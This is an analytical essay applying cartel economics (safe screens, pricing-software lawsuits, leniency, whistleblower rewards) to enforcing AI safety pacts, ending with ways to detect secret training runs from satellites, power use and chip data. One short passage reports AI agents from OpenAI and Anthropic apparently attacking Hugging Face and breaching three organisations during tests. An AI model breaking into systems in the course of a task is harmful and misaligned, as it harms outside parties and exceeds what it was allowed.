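The best statistical evidence of adaptation comes from Japan. In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) examined about 400 tenders held by the city of Tsuchiura between 2007 and 2009. Almost no firm won or lost by a tiny margin, and few winning bids were close to the reserve price. A cartel trying to avoid a screen for suspiciously close bids would produce both patterns. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. A go-between who told each firm what to bid could also have caused the lack of tiny margins, even if the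 cartel wasn't trying to avoid a screen.

Adaptation matters most when it turns a screen into a tool for the cartel. Ortner and colleagues give an example that works like Birch's threat to confess. Two firms with no costs bid repeatedly for contracts with a reserve price of 100. If both bid 100, each wins half the time and earns 50 per contract on average. Suppose they value profit in the next round at 40% of the same profit now. Colluding for ever is then worth 50 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 83, but a firm that bids 99 wins the contract and earns 99 at once, so both firms cheat and the cartel fails.

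Now suppose the authority investigates both firms after any sharp change in the winning price, so a price war would trigger an investigation. If the penalty is large enough, neither firm cheats, and both can charge 100 in a cartel that could not have survived without the threat of investigation.

Ortner and colleagues propose that authorities use only "safe tests". A firm that always makes its most profitable bid, given how the others are bidding, will almost certainly pass a safe test once there are enough data, even if its rivals are colluding. A firm that cheats on its cartel can therefore pass by bidding this way, so its partners cannot use the test to punish it and the cartel gains no new way to enforce its agreement. Safe tests may also limit the cartel, because members who want to pass must give up any bidding pattern that fails, and those patterns may be the most profitable ones.

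One safe test looks for too many near-ties. Preparing a bid costs money, so an honest firm bids only if it expects to earn that cost back. Let k be the cost of preparing a bid, c the cost of doing the work, b the bid and D(b) the chance of winning with it. The firm bids only if D(b) × (b − c) is at least k, which means that b − c is at least k. If cutting the bid by a small amount d would not raise its profit, then

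D(b − d) − D(b) ≤ d / k

The left side is roughly the probability that the lowest rival bid undercuts the firm's by less than d. If k is 2% of the reserve price and d is 0.1%, an honest firm should lose that narrowly in at most 5% of its tenders. If it did so more often, it would have been better off bidding slightly less. A 2011 study of highway contracts in California estimated the cost of preparing a bid at 2.2% to 3.9% of the engineer's estimate, so 2% is a cautious assumption for work of that kind.

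Two colluding firms that both bid the reserve price always fail this test. To pass, they must keep their bids apart, and because no bid can exceed the reserve price, the winner has to charge less. This reduces the cartel's future profits, so its members have less to lose by cheating. Ortner and colleagues show that the cartel collapses if the firms were only just patient enough to collude before the test was used. More patient firms can continue at a lower profit. But if they always keep their bids apart, they leave the gap seen in Tsuchiura, which can be detected by a different safe test that looks for missing close bids.

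The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The firms bid against each other repeatedly and understand the test.
- Costs do not depend on who won earlier contracts, though they can rise or fall with conditions that everyone can see.
- The authority has a long record of bids and has correctly judged which market conditions are plausible.
- An honest firm maximises its profit on each tender separately.

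The result also compares safe tests only with no screening, so it does not show that they beat a cruder screen that catches more cartels. Authorities should not expect safe tests to produce many flags, because in the model any cartel that survives has learned to pass them. The benefit in the model comes from limiting the prices cartels can charge rather than from catching them.

Several of the tests that authorities and economists already use are not safe by this standard. The Swiss rule is probably unsafe because it judges whole tenders, not each firm's conduct. Bajari and Ye's check that similar firms bid alike is also unsafe, because a cartel could bid so that a member who cheated would look different whatever it bid. Their check for correlated bids is safe if their assumptions about costs hold. An honest firm bidding against a cartel could fail Porter and Zona's test, but cartel members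 could not use the test to punish a cheat, because a cheat can always make its bids follow its costs.

An authority can still use a quick, unsafe screen if it investigates only firms that also fail a safe test, because the safe test protects honest firms. However, the combined test will miss any cartel that can pass either part.

### Coordinating through pricing software

The lysine cartel needed an executive to collect its members' sales figures, and the stabiliser cartel needed a consultancy. Software can now collect rivals' figures continuously and recommend a price to each firm. American courts have begun to decide when this amounts to an agreement.

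The first two appeal rulings concern hotels that used software from the same company, Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled against guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. It held that competitors do not break the law just by separately buying licences for the same pricing software, even if prices then rise. According to MLex's *Las Vegas hotels, Cendyn get dismissal of US price-fixing claims affirmed* (2025), the judges found that nothing in the licences or their operation restrained competition among the hotels. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

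In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit allowed guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels to continue their case. The guests allege that each hotel continuously sent its current, non-public room prices and occupancy to Cendyn's Rainmaker program, knew that its rivals did the same, and accepted the recommended price 90% of the time. Allegedly, staff needed special permission to override a recommendation, and Cendyn scored the hotels on how often staff overrode one.

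The guests also argue that the hotels acted against their own interests. A casino-hotel earns most of its money from gambling, so it has a strong reason to keep room prices low to fill its rooms. But according to the complaint, occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue rose by 22%. The court thought a hotel would hold its price while losing guests only if it was confident that its rivals would not undercut it.

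The hotels replied that they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years and could always reject its prices. The court answered that the alleged conspiracy lay in their continued use of the program, not in signing up for it, and that firms can fix a price by agreement even if they do not always charge it. An outside group asked whether petrol stations using the same spreadsheet formulas would also be breaking the law. The judges said that case was different because the stations would not be pooling confidential data or relying on one another to follow the result.

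The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Ninth Circuit never decided the question that the Third Circuit answered. The Las Vegas guests had originally alleged that the hotels agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices, but according to Mondaq they dropped this claim on appeal. Holland & Knight (2026) see an emerging consensus that a claim can survive if competitors pooled non-public data for the program to use, but not otherwise. The Atlantic City ruling takes the guests' allegations as true, so the guests still have to prove them, and the hotels may be able to show that the program did not work as described.

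The Justice Department took a similar view of pooled data in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may train its models only on data at least 12 months old that do not come from current leases. Old data are much less useful to a cartel, because a landlord cannot use last year's rents to see whether a rival is undercutting it today. The Justice Department also wanted limits on RealPage's use of one landlord's private data to advise another, and a ban on surveys to collect such data. The settlement includes no fine and no finding of wrongdoing (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

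Pricing software can make a cartel harder to detect. A program that changes prices several times a day will not produce the steady prices that a variance screen looks for, and no one has to meet or telephone. But the program may leave a complete record of the data it received, the prices it recommended and each time a client overrode them. Investigators who get that record could check the 90% figure directly. They would still have to show that the firms understood what they were doing, and in a criminal case prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

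Better forecasts do not always help a cartel. The Third Circuit cites a study by Miklós-Thal and Tucker that found better forecasts increase a firm's temptation to undercut its rivals when customers are willing to pay high prices.

Neither appeal court considered separate programs that learn, from public prices alone, to stop undercutting each other. If Alder and Birch each bought a different program and the price of salt settled at £72, American prosecutors would have trouble finding an agreement. European law might reach further. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official said in March 2026 that the Commission can pursue collusion through algorithms as a concerted practice or an exchange of information, without proving a formal agreement. But the Commission would still need to show some contact between the firms, and two programs that only watch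 published prices may not provide any.

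## Rewarding the first to report a breach of an AI safety pact

An AI safety pact is an agreement among AI developers to test, limit or slow the development of their most capable systems. A party breaches it by secretly doing what it forbids. Such a pact has the same weakness as Alder and Birch's cartel, since each member does best if it cheats while the others keep their word. A leniency rule might expose the cheats, but in the United States it might also reward someone for exposing the pact itself. In September 2026 subscribers sued four AI developers for agreeing to slow the improvement of their own products. The developers' leaders had publicly backed a slowdown for safety.

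### The pacts on offer

The idea gained force on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up, and proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators access like that of its employees, so that the evaluators could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

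Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Their replies set no limit that a company could later be accused of breaking.

On 29 September, technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), they agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards and check their models in four layers: controls during training and deployment, internal teams that test those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

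Amodei returned to the subject at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he asked for legislation and said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also postponed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on the next one. These are one company's promises, and it can change them without breaking an agreement with a rival. The promise of access has already proved hard to keep in full. In December, the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers were letting evaluators in but not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

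### When the pact looks like a cartel

Suppose Alder and Birch agreed to dig less salt until both had made their mines safer. Either firm could lawfully slow down on its own, but their agreement would reduce supply and could raise the price. Holland & Knight warn that a court could likewise see an agreement to slow AI development as competitors limiting output. If the court found that the agreement had no purpose beyond limiting output, it would condemn the agreement without weighing the safety benefits. If the limit were part of a genuine collaboration, such as joint safety research, the court would weigh its benefits and harms.

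In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument, an engineers' society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. An AI developer can answer that it still competes on price and quality, and that a joint test is very different from a ban on bidding. That answer is weaker if the pact's members have agreed how much computing power each may use.

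The subscribers made this argument in *Buist v. Anthropic*, which they filed in California on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They seek treble damages under the Sherman Act. According to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), they want to represent individuals in the United States who bought subscriptions to the four companies' AI services from 12 September onwards. They say customers will get slower improvements for their money. They want the court to forbid joint limits on the speed of development, on computing and training, and on release dates, while leaving each company free to take its own safety measures.

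*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs, who had no insider, built their case almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. A day later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite these statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

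The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement to slow down. Three words of support from Musk are weak evidence that SpaceXAI promised to do anything, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast each will develop its models. They would also have to show how much better the services would have become without the agreement, which is harder than estimating the price of salt without a cartel.

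Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

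Officials were unreceptive. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, though many of them still wanted the authorities to issue guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

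Much safety cooperation may need no exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the Antitrust Division, said that the law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now heads it, offered to meet with any developer who has a concern and alluded to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq, that statement lets competitors share technical details of threats but not prices or plans. By analogy, developers could tell one another about a flaw in a model or an attack by an agent. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

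A shared warning about a flaw is useful, but a company cannot breach it the way it can breach a limit on training. The limits that most need policing are therefore the most exposed to an antitrust claim. Official guidance would reduce the risk of a government case, but private plaintiffs could still sue.

### Leniency for reporting the pact itself

If the Antitrust Division treated a pact as a criminal conspiracy, the first member to confess could ask for leniency. If it won leniency and helped the plaintiffs, it would owe only single damages to its own subscribers, while the other developers would still face treble damages. An employee who reported the pact could also seek a share of the criminal fine, if the case had the connection to the postal service that the American reward scheme requires. Nobody now offers employees a comparable reward for reporting a breach of the pact.

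This is unlikely to happen to a pact that its members announce. The Division already knows about it, so automatic leniency is unavailable, and Woodward's invitation to talk does not suggest that he is preparing criminal charges. The danger is greater for terms that members keep secret, such as a private understanding about computing limits. Members would be safer if they published every limit, or showed the terms to the Division in advance and asked whether it would object.

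Legislation would remove most of this problem, because developers would not have to agree on anything if a law limited them all. According to La Nación, the laws that Amodei proposed in November would let regulators block a model without adequate safeguards and impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could develop its own successor without human involvement. But Tam notes in *United States*, a survey of American AI law from late November, that the federal bills on AI safety have yet to pass.

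### Who could race to confess

Every member of a cartel has committed the same offence and can report the others, but a breach of a safety pact is usually one company's act. If Alder secretly trains a model beyond the agreed limit, Birch has nothing to confess and probably doesn't know about it. Alder has no reason to hurry to confess, because it has no accomplice who might report it first.

Some people outside Alder's management know about the breach. Engineers run the training, a cloud provider may rent out the computers, and contractors may prepare the data. Their knowledge matters more here than in most cartels because, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out, a data centre training its own successor looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes.

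Potential informants have different reasons to stay silent. An engineer who reports a breach may lose their job, and a cloud provider may lose one of its largest customers. But a provider that also develops AI, as Google does, has an incentive to report, because a report could damage a rival. Its accusations would need checking even if they were sincere.

The body that runs a pact could restore the race to confess by making suppliers liable for knowingly helping with a breach, as the EU did with AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that kept a cartel's records. Suppose that Alder and its cloud provider each face a fine of 100, that the first to report pays nothing, and that the breach is worth 50 to Alder if nobody finds out. Suppose also that there is a 15% chance of discovery if neither reports, and that each is equally likely to be first if both do. Alder then stays silent if it trusts the provider,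 but should confess if it thinks the provider is more than about 35% likely to confess. However, punishing a provider is fair only if it knew what its customer was doing, and many customers would object to being monitored.

### The confession game without a fine

In the confession game, a firm compares the fine and damages it expects if it stays silent with what it would owe after confessing plus the future profit V it would give up. A voluntary pact has no fine, and a breach may not lead to damages. If there are no damages, a company expects to pay nothing for staying silent, so it will keep quiet if it expects any further gain from its breach, however likely it is to be caught.

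Bad publicity can take the place of a fine, but confessing makes it certain. If a company that stays silent has a 15% chance of being discovered then, ignoring future gains, it does better to confess only if the public would forgive more than 85% of the blame.

Recent incidents offer some evidence on how companies report their own failures when they have no promise of leniency. Hugging Face, which hosts AI software, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked it. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic, two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was breaking a pact, and both may have learned of the events late. The cases are still a reason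 for caution about relying on self-reporting, because a company cannot confess to something it doesn't know its systems have done.

A fine changes a company's incentives, especially if insiders might report the breach. The table assumes that a company pays nothing if it confesses, that each insider has a 2% chance of reporting, and that a report always leads to a penalty.

| Insiders who might report | Chance of discovery | Confession pays with no fine | Confession pays with a fine of 100 |
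|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | Never | If V is below 18 |
| 10 | 31% | Never | If V is below 44 |
| 30 | 54% | Never | If V is below 116 |

The members could create their own fine by each leaving a deposit with a neutral body, which would keep the money of any member that cheated. But courts do not enforce illegal contracts, so if a judge decided that the pact was a cartel, a member that cheated could demand its deposit back. Members would therefore need to establish that the pact was legal under antitrust law before relying on deposits.

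Existing law could penalize some breaches of a pact. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It also sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for misleading the public about whether they follow those frameworks. A developer that wrote its pact commitments into its framework would risk this penalty if it secretly broke them, though the amount is small for a company of that size. The FTC can also act against a company that deceives its customers. It is investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, but not over a breach of a pact.

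### Keeping members' trust

A cartel authority wants the members to suspect one another, because suspicion breaks up cartels, but whoever oversees an AI safety pact needs its members to stay in it. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, two developers would both prefer to pause but each fears that the other will race ahead. A reward scheme that produced many rumours of breaches could cause the race that the pact was meant to prevent.

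A pact could adapt the lysine cartel's rule for members that exceeded their allotments. If a developer used 10% more computing than it was allowed, the keeper could subtract the excess from its next allowance, which would compensate the others without ending the pact. But such a rule would look much like an output quota to an antitrust court. Members could avoid exchanging figures directly by reporting to an independent body that told the others only whether each member had kept to its limit.

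Reports of a breach should also go to that body in confidence, because an innocent company might lose its partners' trust if they heard about every allegation before anyone had checked the facts. The body could name a company only after confirming a breach. So that members don't suspect it of hiding breaches, it could publish how many reports it received and how many it confirmed.

### A discount for a company that reports itself

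Competition authorities can safely offer full immunity partly because only one member of a cartel can receive it. A company that breaches an AI safety pact alone has no accomplice who could confess first. It could train a forbidden model, profit from it, and confess without penalty as soon as an employee threatened to report it.

The discount therefore has to be limited. Let F be the fine, p the chance of discovery, G what the company has already gained from the breach and d the share of the fine that the keeper waives. Leaving future gains aside, the discount works if

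G < (1 − d)F < pF

The reduced fine must be at least G, or a company can profit by breaching the pact and then confessing. It must also be no more than pF, or silence costs less on average than confession. If the full fine is 100, the gain is 30 and the chance of discovery is 54%, the reduced fine must be between 30 and 54, which means a discount of 46% to 70%. If the chance of discovery is 15%, silence costs only 15 on average, which is less than the gain, so no discount works.

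A company that expected a 54% chance of discovery would not have broken the pact, since its expected fine would exceed its gain. The discount is useful when the company misjudged the risk, or when managers find that one of their teams has broken the rules. It gives them a reason to report the breach rather than hide it.

The keeper can offer a larger discount on the penalty if it also takes away the gain from the breach. It could require a confessor to shelve the forbidden model, much as American leniency applicants have to repay their customers. This would not remove the whole gain, because the engineers would remember what they had learned. The keeper should also close the offer once it has begun to investigate a specific breach, since there is no second offender whose evidence it needs.

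### What the law offers an insider

The chance of discovery in these examples depends on people who may lose a great deal by speaking up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

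A breach of a voluntary pact falls into the same gap. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would only partly close it. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect employees, former employees and contractors from retaliation if they report violations of federal AI law, security weaknesses that could let others steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. To be protected, an engineer who reported an oversized training run would have to argue that it created such a danger. The bill would not pay informants a reward. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November.

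A House draft from June 2026 also includes whistleblower protections, along with safety audits and incident reporting. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* notes that the draft would override state laws on model development for three years, so an insider might gain a federal protection but lose a state one.

California's AI law protects whistleblowing employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who schedules training runs may know more about a breach but have less protection. Connecticut has adopted rules on internal reporting and whistleblowers, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the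 AI Act, and the Commission's AI Office has a channel for anonymous reports. Anyone with evidence of a breach of the Act can use the channel, but it doesn't cover breaches of a private promise to train more slowly.

### Paying for a report, and checking it

A reward has to outweigh what the informant could lose. If the keeper paid 15% to 30% of the fine, as the American antitrust scheme does, an employee who stood to lose $2 million in shares would need a fine of $6.7 million to $13.3 million to break even. If the report had only an even chance of leading to a penalty, the fine would have to be twice that. The same percentages of California's $1 million maximum would come to only $150,000 to $300,000. It would be cheaper to make members promise, when they join the pact, never to cancel the shares of someone who reports in good faith. That would reduce the reward needed, but the employee would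 still need some reward because the shares might fall in value when the breach became public.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission already offers something close to a bounty. When penalties exceed $1 million, it pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects. A company that secretly broke a safety pact while telling investors it was keeping it might be committing securities fraud, if the breach was important enough to them. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share offering, according to Outlook India, so its statements to investors may soon matter more.

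**Trade secrets.** Evidence of a breach may include the size of a training run or the methods behind it, which would be valuable to rivals. Since 2016, American law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That protection may not cover an employee who gives the same files to a private keeper to report a breach of a pact with no legal force. The pact's members could partly solve this by agreeing in advance to let staff give the keeper confidential material and by barring the keeper from passing it on.

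False reports could outnumber true ones. Suppose the members together employ 10,000 people, and one in a thousand sends a mistaken or malicious report each year, for a total of ten false reports. If one company is in breach and thirty people know, each with a 2% chance of reporting, the keeper can expect 0.6 true reports, so only about one report in eighteen would be true. The keeper would need a quick and private way to check each one, such as asking an embedded evaluator to compare the allegation with the company's computing records. It should pay only for reports that it confirms.

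The evaluator must be free to report what it finds. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm with such a contract has good reason not to upset its client. Members could instead pay into a common fund, and the keeper would choose every evaluator and pay it from the fund.

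The fund could also pay bounties to outsiders, such as a chip supplier with delivery records or a researcher who finds evidence of an undeclared model. A company might then arrange for a friend to report its breach and share the bounty. If the fine were 100 and the bounty 30, the company could end up paying as little as 70. The keeper would therefore have to set the fine high enough that, minus the bounty and any discount for self-reporting, it still exceeded what the company gained from the breach.

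## Looking for a breach of an AI safety pact in public data

Confessions and tips depend on someone inside the company deciding to speak. The body that runs a pact would also want to find breaches from outside, since a company has more reason to report itself if it expects to be caught anyway. Researchers already estimate the size of AI data centres, the number of chips that companies hold and the computing used to develop new models, mostly from public sources. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes many of these estimates.

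### What cartel screens had that a pact lacks

Cartel screens rely on many comparable observations. Swiss researchers had data on hundreds of tenders, and in each one several firms priced the same job at the same time. An AI safety pact might have five members, each with its own chips, customers and plans, and each would train only a few very large models a year.

Economists also knew roughly how honest firms behave, because honest bids follow costs. An honest AI developer's behaviour is much harder to describe. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so very fast growth is normal. A company that kept every promise in a pact could still build data centres to serve its customers.

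Competition authorities had proven cartels to train classifiers on, but nobody has yet proved a breach of an AI safety pact, so trained classifiers are ruled out for now. A pact could create some examples by having a member run a large training job on a date known only to the pact's keeper, then asking outside analysts to find it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends pilot programmes and mock attacks to test verification tools. Staged breaches would show how often a screen misses cheating, though a real cheat would try harder to hide.

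To profit from rigging a contract, a cartel has to submit bids, which the buyer records. But a company that secretly trains a model can profit by using it in its own research, without publishing anything. Some breaches, such as skipping a promised safety test, would hardly change the company's use of chips or power.

One kind of cartel test needs no past cases. Chassang and colleagues asked whether any honest firm, whatever its costs, could have bid as the Japanese firms did. The pact's keeper can similarly ask whether a developer's computers could have done the forbidden work.

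### Satellite images and electricity

A member's breach could appear as an undeclared data centre or one larger than declared. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units outside the building, a row of backup generators and a nearby substation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans to estimate how much power the computers use, then compare the result with permits and company statements. About 80% of the time, the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors can be larger, as when analysts misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

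Satellite images give early warning of new computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) follows a site in Indiana that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Builders began clearing land in February 2024, and Epoch AI judged seven buildings to be running by June 2025. It usually cannot see when a building starts operating, so it uses a rule of thumb of about five months after the roof is complete. A two-week training run in a building that was already operating would not show up in the images.

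Electricity records are more direct evidence of use. Scher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments could share them more readily than other intelligence. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of 500 megawatts (MW).

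A cheat could also generate its own power, which would be easier for a state than for a company. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing, draw about 130 MW. That is within the output range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

Small sites are easiest to hide. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and fits in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling equipment that few buildings of that size have. One with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one satellite classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones.

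### How long a forbidden run would take

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first, with 1,037 MW for computing equipment. According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Grok 4 is a SpaceXAI model. The table shows how long New Carlisle would take to repeat that run if the site were full of H100s.

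| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power per H100 | 700 W × 1.82 for the rest of its server × 1.14 for other computing equipment | 1,452 W |
| Number of H100s | 1,037 MW ÷ 1,452 W | 714,000 |
| Peak speed | 714,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | 1.41 × 10²¹ a second |
| Speed during training | 30% to 50% of peak | 4.2 to 7.1 × 10²⁰ a second |
| Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations | | 8 to 14 days |

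Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the chip's power, the server factor and the 30% to 50% range, and its *Methodology* gives the other two factors. The peak speed is for 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs use.

The site actually uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI rates its capacity as equal to 818,000 H100s, 15% more than the figure in the table. Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which the site could supply in 12.5 days, a similar answer to the table's. If the power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the table's range widens to between 6 and 19 days. The size of the Grok 4 run is also uncertain, because SpaceXAI's public statements about it are vague.

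By this calculation, the site's user could not finish such a run in a weekend, but could finish one during a six-week pause with weeks to spare. Over a year, the user could finish at least 26.

The calculation does not show whether the site is training a model, because the same chips can also answer users' questions, and a site can do both at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. If half of New Carlisle were serving users, a training run of Grok 4's size on the other half would take 16 to 27 days, and the site would look the same from above as one that was only serving users.

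A company can also use more capacity than one site provides. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reports that New Carlisle is part of a project that covers three states.

The bound is more useful for clearing small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed legal limits on a training run that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 40% of peak speed, the times are:

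| H100s at the site | Visibility to satellites | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ | Run of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 714,000 | Obvious | 10 days | 30 minutes |
| 10,000 | Usually found | 2 years | 35 hours |
| 1,000 | Hard to distinguish | 20 years | 15 days |
| 100 | No distinctive sign | 200 years | 5 months |

If a pact limited training runs to about the computation used for Grok 4, a single site too small for satellites to find would take so long to exceed the limit that the pact's enforcer could ignore it. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a developer could exceed it with the chips in one shipping container. Better algorithms make detection harder over time, because developers need less computation to reach the same capability and the enforcer would have to lower the limit. A developer might also spread one run over several small sites.

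### Chip purchases and spending

A member that planned to break a limit on computing might buy more chips than its declared work needed. Data on chip sales arrive fairly early. Epoch AI assumes that chips come into use about a quarter after they are sold, and on 4 November 2026 its *Data Insights* published an estimate of the chip designer Broadcom's third-quarter shipments.

The innocent explanation is usually growth. OpenAI has reported that its computing capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A screen that flagged any developer whose capacity at least tripled in a year would have flagged OpenAI twice, even though there was no pact to breach.

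A forbidden run would also cost little compared with a developer's budget. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so a run that expensive would use about 1% of its computing budget.

A company can hide how much hardware it uses by renting it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the chips appear in the accounts of Amazon, Microsoft and other suppliers. Some chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for.

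### Model releases and test scores

If a member releases a model much better than the pact's limits should allow, it may have broken them. This evidence arrives late, since companies do most of the computing for a model several months before releasing it, according to Epoch AI. During a pause, the timing of a release might be more suspicious than the model's quality. A major new model released three weeks after the pause ended would be hard to explain unless the company had trained it earlier.

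Epoch AI sometimes estimates how much computing power was used to train a model by comparing its scores on standard tests with those of models whose training is known. The method is weak because better training techniques can raise scores without more computing, and more training doesn't always raise scores much. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, although its developer had pretrained it on more data than any other model.

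Epoch AI labels some of its estimates "speculative", which means they have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 31 of the truth. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, has this label. The resulting range, about 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁷, covers most of the limits that researchers have proposed, so the estimate cannot show that a developer has exceeded any of them. A developer that cheats can also release a weaker version of its model, or keep the model for its own staff.

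### Job advertisements and publications

A company that advertised for engineers to run very large training jobs during a pause would look suspicious, and the advertisements would appear before the new staff did any work. But an honest company might be hiring for when the pause ends, and a company breaking the pact could avoid notice by moving existing staff or using a recruiter who does not name the client.

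Publications are even harder to interpret. A team that stops publishing may be working in secret, but AI developers also have commercial reasons to withhold research, and a paper on a forbidden method would appear only after the work was done. Only two of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring researchers' employment.

### False positives with five members

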